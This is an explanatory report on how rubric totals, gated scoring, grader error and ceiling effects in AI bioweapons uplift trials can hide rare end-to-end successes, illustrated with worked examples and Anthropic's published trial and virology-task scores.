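# How Scoring Choices in Bioweapons Uplift Trials Can Hide Rare Successes

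## What an uplift trial measures and why rare successes matter

An uplift trial measures how much access to an AI model changes what people can do. The organisers set a difficult task, let one group of participants use the model, restrict another group to ordinary tools such as internet search, and compare the results. In biosecurity trials, the tasks stand in for parts of making a biological weapon. AI developers use the results to help judge how dangerous a model would be if someone misused it.

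A human uplift study measures how far a general-purpose AI model "impacts human performance on a task", relative to the tools people already have. This definition comes from Patricia Paskov and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, and is used in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. Such studies often assign participants to groups at random, so that only chance and the model can explain a difference between the groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a framework of 33 guidelines for randomised studies of this kind, contrasts RAND's broad definition with that of the UK's AI Safety Institute, which ties uplift studies to real-world harm by bad actors. Although "uplift" implies improvement, a model that gives bad advice can make people worse at a task,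 and a trial has to be able to record that too.

### Written plans and laboratory work

Uplift trials in biology come in two forms. In a written trial, participants write a plan or protocol and experts grade it. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has run several. In the trials described in its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed list of key steps. Plans written with the Claude 4 models scored much higher and contained substantially fewer critical failures. The groups were small, with eight to ten people in each according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Anthropic's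 later virology protocol trials, whose participants were trained biologists, were also written trials.

In a laboratory trial, participants do the physical work, usually on a harmless substitute for the dangerous material. These trials cost far more and take longer. A 2024 Anthropic pilot with eight participants and fairly basic procedures produced no evidence of uplift.

Neither form closely reproduces the threat. Many of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed considered paper exercises a highly dubious proxy for realistic threat pathways. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, point out that written trials don't measure physical skill, which people learn by doing, and barely test whether someone could obtain the necessary facilities. Documents also have their own scoring problem. *Principles and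 Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI can raise scores through superficial fluency or length, without improving the underlying ability.

According to Ho and Berg, laboratory trials may overstate uplift if the substitute task is too easy or the organisers supply equipment that a real attacker would struggle to obtain. They may understate it if the schedule is too short or if paid volunteers care less about the result than an attacker would. Organisers of either form of trial must also choose between following a whole pathway and studying a few of its steps closely, and this choice limits which outcomes they can record.

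### The terms, with a bicycle

Suppose forty people each receive an unassembled bicycle. Twenty may ask an AI model for help, and the other twenty may only search the web. Each group is an arm of the trial, and the web-search group is the internet-only control arm. The organisers record an outcome for each person, which is the quantity they will compare between arms. It could be the minutes taken, the points earned, or whether the bicycle works. If they choose points, they need a rubric, which is a list of graded items with points attached. The rubric might give one point for fitting the pedals on the correct sides, one for a straight saddle, and so on up to twenty.

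Fitting the chain is a critical step because the whole job fails without it, however well the person did the rest. Leaving the chain off is a critical failure, meaning an error at a critical step that is enough by itself to make the attempt fail. A person who fits the saddle crooked only loses a point. End-to-end completion is a yes-or-no measure of whether somebody can ride the bicycle for a lap of the car park, regardless of points.

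Now let both arms average 14 points out of 20, while four people in the AI arm ride their lap and only one in the control arm does. A difference of this kind, among the few best performers, is a tail effect, and it need not move the average at all. (With twenty people per arm, four against one could easily be luck. That difficulty returns below.)

### The threshold that a trial informs

Developers run these trials to help decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which their own policies call for stronger safeguards. One example is CB-1 (chemical and biological weapons threat model 1), the threshold for known weapons in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2023) introduced and has since revised many times. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that a model has CB-1 capabilities if it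 can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic technical background.

This wording specifies the kind of participant a trial needs but leaves the scoring open. It describes a whole task, from obtaining a weapon to deploying it, which sounds much more like end-to-end completion than like points on a rubric. But "significantly help" is not quantified. The description could fit a model that makes every user slightly more competent, or one that enables two users in a hundred to complete the whole task and does nothing for the other ninety-eight. Whoever scores the trial has to choose which of these to look for.

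Anthropic concedes in the same document that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes. It conservatively treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities because the model is generally more capable than predecessors it already treated that way, and it notes that it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, observes that the company has therefore shifted its attention to whether models can replace or speed up expert researchers, and asks it to scale up evaluations with human participants. Uplift trials are thus no longer the sole basis for the CB-1 decision on Anthropic's newest models, but they still matter for any developer that wants to argue that its model falls below such a threshold.

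### Why a few successes can carry the risk

The harm from misuse comes from attempts that work. If *N* people attempt a task and a share *p* of them complete it, the expected number of successes is

*N* × *p*.

A trial can provide some evidence about *p*, although an average rubric score does not give its value. A trial cannot measure *N*, which depends on how many people want to do harm. AI access might also increase *N* by making the task look feasible.

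A hypothetical example shows how differently the mean score and the expected number of successes can change. Suppose 200 people make an attempt, and 1% complete it without AI and 3% with it. Expected successes rise from two to six. If the additional completers would otherwise have scored 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and now score 1, the mean score rises by 0.01, which nobody would notice in a trial of ordinary size. Now suppose a model raises every participant's score from 0.4 to 0.6, but they all still fail a critical step. The mean score rises by half, while expected successes remain at zero.

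Small completion rates also matter more when many people try. With 50 independent attempts and a 2% chance of completion in each, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If the chance in each attempt is 4%, that probability rises to about 87%.

The share of participants who complete the task is also an average, with each person scored one or zero. The argument is therefore only against averaging the wrong quantity. It gives no reason to focus on individual top performers, because a brilliant participant in the AI arm might have succeeded without the model, and nobody can check this when each person takes part in only one arm. The value of *p* in a trial also does not equal *p* in the world. McCaslin and colleagues note that researchers cannot recruit terrorists and must guess which of their traits matter.

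### The case for averages

The most practical advantage of average scores is that they require fewer participants. Power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. By the usual textbook formula, a trial with 80% power to detect a rise in completion from 5% to 10%, at the conventional 5% significance level, needs about 430 people in each arm. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation in mean score, it needs about 63. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter level of 0.5% for novel causal claims, which raises both figures by about 70%. An organiser with ten people per arm who records only completion will probably learn very little, because a group of ten with a true completion rate of 5% has a 60% chance of producing no completers.

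A broad shift in skill also matters. If a task has ten critical steps and a participant passes each one independently with probability 0.90, the chance of passing all ten is 0.90^10, or about 35%. If each probability rises to 0.95, that chance rises to about 60%. A five-point increase in the average step score therefore increases completion by about twenty-five points, so a modest change in the mean is a serious warning in a task like this. If nobody in either arm finishes, scores on the separate steps may be the only sign that people are getting closer.

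Some researchers object to seeking a single verdict at all. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* favours estimates of effect size with confidence intervals over yes-or-no significance tests. Completion can still be the outcome under this approach, because a difference in completion rates can be reported with a confidence interval. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small laboratory study, goes further. After trial runs with volunteers, the researchers concluded that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies because the context varies too much, and that these studies should aim for a rich description of how AI changes the way people work. They add that regulators and designers do not currently face a "go/no-go" choice that needs one unambiguous answer.

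The last claim is hard to reconcile with a threshold like CB-1, where a developer either applies the extra safeguards or does not. Still, Anthropic made that choice for Mythos 5.1 while admitting it could not be sure, so a yes-or-no decision can rest on less clear-cut evidence. The statistical argument for averages is stronger. It justifies recording scores, especially in small trials, but it does not turn a mean score into an estimate of how many people would succeed. The ten-step calculation works only because the model helped at every critical step.

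### Four stages at which scoring loses information

Scoring has four stages: grading each step of a participant's work, totalling the participant's grades, fitting the total onto a scale, and summarising the results of each trial arm for decision-makers. Each stage uses only the output of the previous one, so even a careful summary cannot correct errors made in grading.

Graders reduce messy work to a pass, a fail or a few points. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues re-examined records from an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices and found a case where this had hidden important detail. In one step, participants had to pick the right materials from a supplied set. In the AI arm, 60 people requested materials, and the original coding passed 56 of them. Many had requested wrong items along with the right ones, and their notebooks showed that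 only 33 used a correct selection in their last attempt. Four of those 33 then chose an unsuitable method. Of the 29 who could still have succeeded, 12 did.

The grade changed the apparent cause of failure. A success rate of 12 out of 56 (21%) suggests that people knew what to do but lacked the manual skill. If the rate is instead 12 out of 29 (41%), much of the failure seems to come from choices made before the hands-on work, and the AI models had often failed to help with those choices. Rodriguez and colleagues caution that nobody can know whether the people who chose wrongly would have failed later anyway.

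The organisers then add up the points. Under the bicycle rubric, a person who does everything perfectly except fit the chain scores 19 out of 20. Another person, who leaves the saddle crooked, the bell loose and the reflector off, scores 17 but has a bicycle that can be ridden. When the organisers keep only the totals, the person who failed ranks above the one who succeeded.

The limits of the scale can then erase differences that the totals would have shown. In Anthropic's 2024 pilot, all participants, including those with only the internet, did surprisingly well on every task, which left little room for an AI advantage to appear. A scale can also make a stated threshold impossible to reach. Ho and Berg noticed that the planning trial for Claude Opus 4 had an internet-only baseline of 25% and a threshold for significant additional risk at five times that baseline, or 125%. The published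 description did not say whether scores could exceed 100%.

Last, the analyst summarises the arm's scores, usually as a mean. An arm of twenty people who all score 0.5 and fail has the same mean as an arm where ten people score 0 and ten score 1 and complete the task.

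## Rubric totals and partial credit

When a grader has marked every step of a participant's plan or laboratory work, somebody has to turn those marks into one score. The simplest way is to add them up. Suppose a rubric has *n* steps. Let *g*ᵢ be the grade for step *i*, from 0 for a complete miss to 1 for full marks, and let *w*ᵢ be the weight that the rubric's writers gave the step. The additive score is

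*S* = (*w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*g*ₙ) ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ).

The fractional score is the points earned divided by the points available. A participant who loses a point on one step can make up for it on any other.

Gated scoring removes that possibility for the critical steps. The grader marks each of the *k* critical steps as a pass (1) or a fail (0), and the scorer multiplies the results:

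*G* = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₖ.

A single zero makes the product zero, so *G* equals 1 only for a participant who passed every critical step. The rest of the rubric is still useful, because reporting *G* × *S* gives zero to every failed attempt and ranks the others by quality.

A gated score in a written trial is still weaker evidence than end-to-end completion. *G* = 1 means only that a grader found no fatal mistake on paper. The procedure might still fail if the rubric's writers overlooked a critical step or the grader missed an error.

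### A score of 90% for a failed attempt

On a hypothetical task with ten equally weighted steps, three of them critical, Ada passes nine steps but misses a critical one. Ben passes all three critical steps and four of the other seven.

| | Critical steps passed | Other steps passed | Additive score | Gated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2 of 3 | 7 of 7 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Ben | 3 of 3 | 4 of 7 | 0.70 | 1 |

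Ada scores 0.20 higher than Ben, although only Ben's attempt works. With these weights, any total from 0.30 to 0.90 can come from either a failed or a successful attempt. If every combination of passed steps were equally likely, 70% of people scoring 0.90 would have passed all three critical steps, compared with 47% of those scoring 0.80 and 29% of those scoring 0.70. These shares would be lower if the critical steps were the hardest.

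Giving critical steps more weight can correct the ranking, but only if the weights are very large. Suppose each ordinary step carries one point and each critical step carries *w* points. The worst successful attempt earns 3*w* points, and the best failed attempt earns 2*w* + 7. The successful attempt scores higher only if *w* is greater than 7, so each critical step must be worth more than all seven ordinary steps together. With *w* = 8, the lowest successful score is 24 out of 31 (77%) and the highest failed score is 23 out of 31 (74%). The ranking is now correct, but the two scores differ by only three percentage points.

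Real trials have had participants like Ada. Before its bioweapons planning trial for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, Anthropic decided that an average score of 80% in the AI arm would indicate capabilities that called for stricter safeguards. One participant, an Anthropic employee, scored 91%, but nobody in either arm produced a convincing plan without critical failures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports that in the trial for Claude Opus 4, a few months later, the AI arm averaged 63% and the control arm 25%, and every participant had critical failures.

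High totals can therefore go with failed attempts in practice. Neither trial could show the full ranking reversal, because neither had a Ben.

### Small gains per step, large gains in completion

Ada and Ben differ in which steps they passed. Rubric totals also distort results when every step is critical and people differ only in how reliably they perform. Extending the earlier example of ten independent critical steps to a wider range of values shows how unevenly completion rises with score.

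| Chance of passing each step | Average additive score | Chance of passing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

On the additive scale, a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 is four times as large as a rise from 0.90 to 0.95. But among a hundred participants, the first would produce about three more completions and the second about twenty-five. How much a gain in points matters therefore depends on where on the scale it began.

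The standard economic model of this pattern comes from Kremer (1993), *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, which treats production as a series of tasks in which a mistake in any one can dramatically reduce the product's value. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because one of its thousands of components, the O-rings, malfunctioned at a low launch temperature. In the model, a worker's skill *q* is the expected share of the product's maximum value that remains after that worker's task. Mistakes by different workers are independent, and expected output is proportional to *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ. Firms cannot replace quality with quantity, for example by hiring two mediocre chefs instead of one good one. Kremer used the model to explain how small differences in skill could produce very large differences in productivity and wages between countries.

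In this model, an improvement at one task is worth more when the other tasks go well, and the same would hold for help from an AI. Suppose an AI's advice raises someone's chance of passing one critical step from 0.50 to 1. For a novice with a 0.50 chance at each of the other nine steps, the chance of completing the task rises by a tenth of a percentage point. For a more competent person with a 0.95 chance at each of the others, it rises by about 32 points. The expected additive score rises by 0.05 in both cases, so the rubric total shows the same uplift even though the advice helps the second person far more.

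Kremer's definition of skill also shows how step grades can be ambiguous. A *q* of 0.95 could describe a worker who performs perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise ruins the product, or one who always preserves 95% of its value. The difference might not matter to a clothing firm, since garments with slight imperfections still sell (at half price in Kremer's example), but it would matter a great deal in a shuttle launch. Similarly, an average grade of 0.95 on a step could come from a group in which nineteen out of twenty people did it perfectly, or from one in which everybody made the same small mistake. If that mistake makes the whole task fail, nobody in the second group completes it.

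The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. Suppose ten critical steps have an average score of 0.90. If nine people in ten pass every step and the tenth passes none, the completion rate is also 0.90, but if everybody misses exactly one step, it is zero. The average alone therefore shows only that the completion rate is between zero and 0.90. The rate will tend to be higher than the calculation predicts if the same skilled people do well at every step, and lower if one difficult step stops almost everybody.

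Kremer also considers a variant in which production has several stages and workers can detect a defective item before they waste more work on it. Similarly, a trial participant who notices a failed step may be able to repeat it. If each attempt at a step has a 0.70 chance of success and each failed step can be repeated once, the chance of passing a step rises to 0.91, and the chance of completing all ten rises from 3% to 39%. A scorer who applied the gate only to first attempts would miss most of those successes.

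### Near misses, late steps and accidental weights

Partial credit distorts scores most at the critical steps. Suppose graders give half marks for a critical step that a participant does nearly right. Somebody who nearly passes all three critical steps in Ada's task, and does the other seven perfectly, scores 0.85 despite making three mistakes that would each cause the attempt to fail. The materials step in the 153-novice laboratory trial had a milder version of this problem, because the original coding passed people who had requested wrong items along with the right ones.

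A near miss may still be a warning, because a person who notices the mistake might correct it. Whether people notice depends partly on the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, experts who probed the model for dangerous biological knowledge found that it tended to elaborate on flawed assumptions without challenging them, and that it stated speculative predictions as confidently as established protocol steps. Someone who relied on such a model might never learn that a step was slightly wrong.

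Test designers can withhold credit for near misses by putting a gate inside a single item. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio did this in a virology test whose questions combine images with several true-or-false statements. In the version that Anthropic uses, a model earns the point for a question only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Human experts averaged 22.1%. If each question had five statements, someone who judged each of them correctly 74% of the time would also score about 22%. Someone can therefore know a fair amount and still score low on gated items, whereas an additive score would have shown that knowledge.

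Giving marks for steps after a fatal error is mainly a problem in written trials. A participant whose ten-step plan fails at step two can still describe the remaining eight steps correctly and score 0.90. In a laboratory, the same person would have nothing left to work on unless the organisers provided a fresh sample. If each of ten independent steps has a 90% chance of success, marking every step gives a mean score of 0.90, while stopping at the first failure gives 0.59. The completion rate is 0.35 under either rule. Marks for the later steps give some indication of what the participant could do if somebody else repaired the early error, but the attempt still fails.

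Rubric weights can also be wrong without anyone having chosen them. If every item carries one point, a step's weight is the number of items the writers split it into. Record-keeping and ordering supplies divide easily into many small items, while a decision on which the whole procedure depends may be only one. In a forty-item rubric, that decision counts for 2.5% of the total, less than a participant would lose by leaving three containers unlabelled. Long, tidy documents also score easily on small items, which adds to the advantage that fluent AI-assisted writing may already have with graders.

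Revising a rubric can change a model's apparent effect. Anthropic first reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised planning scores to about 2.1 times the control level. When it published the Claude Opus 4 results, Anthropic put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift at 1.53 times, using a rubric that the consultancy Deloitte had updated since the first report. Different items, different weights or stricter grading could each produce such a drop. The original figure also combined results from employees and outside participants, so the two figures may not be based on exactly the same people.

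### Critical errors in clinical examinations

Medical schools face a similar choice when deciding whether a student is fit to treat patients. Many use an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which candidates move between stations and perform a clinical task at each. *Setting defensible minimum-stations-passed standards in OSCE-type assessments* explains that scoring is compensatory if good performance in some parts can make up for weaker performance in others. A conjunctive standard adds a requirement that candidates must meet whatever their total score.

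*Conjunctive standards in OSCEs* (Homer and Russell, 2021) reports that many institutions require candidates to pass a minimum number of stations as well as reach the overall pass mark. They usually do this to prevent excessive compensation, where high scores at some stations offset failures at others. Homer and Russell also found little discussion of the practice in the medical education literature, so its popularity is weak evidence that examiners have set the minimum well. *Setting defensible minimum-stations-passed standards in OSCE-type assessments* proposes a method for setting the minimum and concludes that in many settings this method is easier to defend than a number fixed in advance.

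The University of Aberdeen's *MBChB OSCE passmark* goes further, requiring medical students to reach the overall pass mark and also pass at least two-thirds of the stations. Some stations, such as resuscitation, may also have "sudden death" triggers, which fail a student who misses a critical criterion even if their score for the station is a pass.

Only the trigger would help with Ada and Ben, because both clear a two-thirds minimum: Ada passed 90% of her steps and Ben 70%. Such a minimum limits how many steps a person can fail but ignores which steps the task depends on. Even Aberdeen's trigger fails the student at only one station, and other stations can make up for it, whereas in an uplift trial an error at a critical step ruins the whole attempt.

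Aberdeen's rule shows that examiners expect some students to earn a passing score and still commit a critical error, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Even a reliable rate for medical students would be a poor guide to biology trials, because the tasks, graders and participants are different.

Medical schools can also tolerate a somewhat overstrict gate more easily than trial organisers can. Wrongly failing a competent student harms the student but no patient, whereas wrongly failing an attempt that would have worked makes the AI model look safer than it is. Before trial organisers call a step critical, they therefore need good evidence that the task cannot succeed without it. Otherwise they may discard the rare successes that gated scoring is supposed to reveal.

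### Disagreement between graders

Both formulas use the step grades as given, although graders make mistakes. *A pilot study of marking accuracy and mental workload* found that clinical examiners made an average marking error of 0.47 per item for borderline-fail performances, but only 0.24 for excellent ones. The study was small and tested only medical examiners. If the pattern also holds in biology, grades in uplift trials may be less accurate, because most attempts are flawed and few are excellent.

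Random grading errors affect totals less than gates. Homer (2022), in *Pass/fail decisions and standards*, notes that examiners differ in how strict they are, but the stated strength of the OSCE is that such errors may largely balance out over the whole examination. Suppose a grader misjudges each step 10% of the time, independently. The total for a ten-step task will typically be off by about one point. With a gate on three critical steps, a participant who passed all three has a 27% chance of being failed. If all ten steps are critical, that chance is 65%. A wrongly awarded pass is less likely, since a participant who missed exactly one of three critical steps has about an 8% chance of passing the gate.

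Random grading errors can therefore make a gated score badly understate success. Organisers can reduce this problem by grading the critical steps more carefully. If a second grader and a discussion between the two graders reduced the error rate on those steps to 2%, the chance of wrongly failing a participant who passed all three would fall from 27% to 6%. The rest of the rubric would still need to be graded only once.

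The balancing argument also works only for errors that are unrelated to each other. If all graders share a misconception about one step, or if a lenient grader marks most of the AI arm, adding up more items will not remove the error.

Anthropic had outside experts hand-grade its models' answers to 33 questions about biological weapons, and described the scoring reliability as low. Expert graders are also expensive and slow, which is one reason to try software. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated grader for laboratory protocols. The researchers, at RAND, asked 11 language models to write instructions for common laboratory techniques and applied rubrics to the answers. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both now old models, scored highest, and results across the models correlated with general reasoning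 ability.

Preliminary checks suggested that the automated grader matched human experts in applying the rubrics, but the RAND team wants a more rigorous study of its accuracy before anyone draws firm conclusions. The accuracy that matters for uplift trials is accuracy at critical steps. If two graders each award nine points out of ten, but one deducted a point for labelling and the other for a fatal mistake, a comparison of totals would count this as perfect agreement.

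Persaud and colleagues also name clarity and the sequence of steps as unsolved problems in rubric design. Sequence matters for partial credit because a grader who checks items off a list may give full marks to correct steps in an order that could not work. An automated grader has the clear advantage that organisers can cheaply apply it to every participant in both arms. It removes differences between human graders, but if its standard is wrong, every participant will be graded by that wrong standard.

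### What partial credit can detect

Rubric totals can show progress long before anyone completes the task. Suppose a task has ten independent critical steps and a model raises the chance of passing each from 0.40 to 0.60. The average score rises by twenty points. If people differ only by luck, about ten participants per arm are enough to detect this with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, and somewhat more are needed if they also differ in skill. The completion rate rises from 0.01% to 0.6%, and a trial would need well over a thousand people per arm to detect that. A developer who recorded only completion would see nobody finish in either arm and might conclude that the model made no difference.

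This is the strongest argument for partial credit, because developers want a warning before the first success. But as in the earlier ten-step example, the argument holds only if the model helps at the critical steps.

Partial credit also makes room for unusual solutions. A gate that accepts only the approach its designers had in mind would fail a working alternative. For a set of computational biology tasks, Anthropic graded each output on a continuous scale so that a model could receive credit for a variety of approaches, though it acknowledged that this made grading more complicated. But flexible grading is difficult to get right. Anthropic left the same set out of its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview because of new concerns about how it had specified and scored the tasks.

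Organisers can calculate both *S* and *G* from the same step grades, so they do not have to choose one formula when they collect the data. The rubric that Anthropic now uses for its virology protocol trials, with 96 points and 18 critical-failure gates, allows for both. If organisers keep only the totals, nobody can later work out which participants resembled Ada and which resembled Ben.

### The long-form virology tasks

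The rules for partial credit matter most when a score is close to a threshold, as several scores on Anthropic's long-form virology tasks have been. In these automated tests, an AI model uses software tools to work through a long design problem. They are not uplift trials, because they have no human participants, but Anthropic has used them alongside its trials to assess the risk from known biological weapons. It developed the tasks with SecureBio, Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science. Each task has one part on workflow design and another on laboratory protocols.

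Anthropic's descriptions don't make clear how it calculates the final score. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic stated that success required "accurate completion of all 13 subtasks", which describes gated scoring. It then reported a score of 69.7% under its "most conservative approach". The model may have completed all 13 subtasks in 69.7% of its attempts, or it may have earned 69.7% of the available credit without ever completing all of them. A simple count of passed subtasks does not fit, since nine out of thirteen is 69.2%. The calculation must include something else, such as an average over several attempts, unequal weights or partial credit within subtasks.

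For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported scores under two new labels, a "max of 5" of 0.83 on one task and a "pass@5" of 0.720 on the other, without a formula for either. The best of five pass-or-fail results can only be 0 or 1, so the 0.83 must include partial credit or an average. "Pass@5" usually means the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. If it means that here and applies to the whole task, a single attempt would succeed about 22% of the time. If Anthropic calculated it for each subtask and then averaged, the model may never have completed the whole task.

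Another problem with taking the best of several attempts is that a user may not be able to tell which one is best. Anthropic recognised this in a different test, where Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on a set of creative biology questions but scored 0.81 when the evaluators kept the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic preferred the average because an adversary would be unable to verify which answers were correct. The same objection applies to the best of five attempts at a virology task, unless the user can recognise a good attempt. A reasonable reply is that a safety test should estimate the most a model can do and err on the side of caution.

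In 2025, Anthropic treated a score below 50% on these tasks as evidence that a model did not need the stricter safeguards, and a score above 80% as evidence that it did. Scores in between called for further evaluation. By the time of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic was using 0.80 as a "benchmark of notable capability" for what it now called an end-to-end score. It referred readers to its earlier system cards for the details and said that it had not changed how it ran the tests. The published scores, in order of the models' release, are below.

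| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.83 | 0.720 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.845 | 0.912 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.802 | 0.872 |

Claude Mythos Preview exceeded the benchmark on both tasks, but on the first it did so by only one point, and Claude Opus 4.6 had missed it by one point. Older models had already scored higher on that task. (Anthropic described the Claude Opus 4.5 results as exceeding those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is true only of the second task.) The models became much more capable over this period, so the lack of any upward trend on the first task suggests that random variation, changes in scoring or a few persistent errors account for much of the difference between their scores. The two-point gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview is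 therefore weak evidence of a difference in capability.

The larger uncertainty is whether 0.81 and 0.94 are completion rates or average grades. If they are completion rates, Claude Mythos Preview finished the first task in 81% of its attempts and the second in 94%. If they are average grades over 13 independent and equally reliable subtasks, the completion rates would be about 6% and 45%. The phrase "end-to-end score" fits both readings.

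Claude Opus 5's scores of 0.802 and 0.872 also had fewer other results to support them. Anthropic judged that the model, released in July 2026, did not advance the frontier beyond Claude Mythos 5, so it ran only automated biology tests, without uplift trials or expert red-teaming.

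## Floor and ceiling effects

Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.94 on the second virology task, so a better model can score at most 0.06 higher. Uplift trials can have the same limit. A ceiling effect is the loss of information that occurs when most participants score at or near the top of the scale. A floor effect is the same loss at the bottom, where a person who nearly succeeded at the first item and a person who had no idea both score zero. Either way, an AI model may help people a great deal while their scores barely change.

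### The same gain at different difficulties

Suppose that skill at a task follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), that everyone above a certain skill level completes the task, and that AI access raises each person's skill by one standard deviation. The number of extra completions then depends on the task's difficulty, meaning how far the required skill level is above or below the control arm's average.

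| Skill required, relative to control average | Control arm completing | AI arm completing | Gain in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations above | 0.13% | 2.3% | 2.1 | 17 |
| 2 above | 2.3% | 15.9% | 13.6 | 7.0 |
| 1 above | 15.9% | 50% | 34.1 | 3.2 |
| Equal | 50% | 84.1% | 34.1 | 1.7 |
| 1 below | 84.1% | 97.7% | 13.6 | 1.2 |
| 2 below | 97.7% | 99.9% | 2.1 | 1.02 |

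The model is equally helpful in every row, but the gain in percentage points is sixteen times as large in the middle of the table as at either end. The ratio, by contrast, is very large for the hardest task and close to 1 for the easiest, so a trial that reports only the ratio will make the same model look dangerous on hard tasks and harmless on easy ones.

A rubric total compresses differences less because it combines many items of different difficulty, but it still cannot fall below zero or exceed full marks.

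### A 17-fold rise that a trial would probably miss

The hardest task in the table is closest to the situation that worries biosecurity researchers, in which almost no novice could succeed unaided. With 75 people per arm, the expected number of completions is 0.1 in the control arm and 1.7 in the AI arm. (The laboratory trial with 153 novices had arms of about this size, and few people in either arm completed the whole task.)

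There is a 16% chance that nobody in either arm finishes. If nobody in the control arm finishes, at least six people in the AI arm must finish for the difference to be significant at the 5% level by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. The chance of a significant result is below 1%, even though the true completion rate is 17 times as high in the AI arm.

A result of zero out of 75 is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because the true completion rate could still be as high as 3.9% at 95% confidence. At that rate, about 39 of every thousand people who attempted the task would succeed.

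The ratio of 17 is only a rough guide, because it depends on the far tail of the bell curve, where organisers have almost no data. Suppose one participant in fifty has useful experience that the organisers failed to notice, and half of these people complete the task whether or not they have AI. The control rate rises to 1.1% and the AI rate to 3.2%. The gain is still 2.1 percentage points, but the ratio falls from 17 to less than 3.

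### The five-fold threshold in Anthropic's 2025 trial

Ratios have a strict upper limit when scores do. If the control arm's average fractional score is *C*, and nobody can score more than 1, then

AI arm's average ÷ *C* ≤ 1 ÷ *C*.

The AI arm can score at most ten times the control average when that average is 10%, and at most twice the control average when it is 50%, even if every participant produces perfect work.

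This limit matters for the Claude Opus 4 planning trial, which had 8 to 10 people in each group. Anthropic reported average scores of 63% ± 13% with Claude Opus 4, 42% ± 11% with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and 25% ± 13% with neither. It calculated an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. According to its threat analysis, an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk at acceptable levels, while "total uplift ≥ 5× (or raw uplift ≥ 0.8)" would create significant additional risk.

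Because the scale stops at 100%, the AI group's average could be at most four times the control group's 25%, so it could not have reached the five-fold threshold that Ho and Berg questioned. Whether it could have reached the alternative threshold of 0.8 depends on what "raw uplift" means. If it means the difference between the two averages, the group could not have reached 0.8 either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. If it means an average of 0.8 in the AI group, similar to the 80% that Anthropic had used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the group could have reached it with only 3.2 times the control average.

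With a control average of 20%, a five-fold ratio and a difference of 0.8 would both have been possible, but only if everyone in the AI group had scored perfectly. Anthropic may have expected a control score of about 20%, though this is a guess. Anthropic says it adopted a threshold similar to the one from its threat analysis, even though it regards written trials as much weaker proxies for real attacks. A five-fold rise makes sense for real success rates, which could go from 1% to 5%, but rubric scores that start at 25% can rise at most four-fold.

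The unreachable threshold seems to have done little harm in this case. Claude Opus 4's 2.53 was below even the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable, but Anthropic judged it close enough that it could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards. It applied them as a precaution. A company that followed its thresholds mechanically would have concluded that the stricter safeguards were unnecessary.

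The small control group also makes the ratio and its upper limit uncertain, because both depend on the control average. The limit would be 8.3 if the true control average was 12%, but 2.6 if it was 38%, which would make the 2.8 threshold impossible to reach. If the published margins are treated as 95% intervals, the Claude Opus 4 ratio has a rough interval of 1.4 to 4.4. That range runs from a modest improvement to a ratio above the limit at the measured control average.

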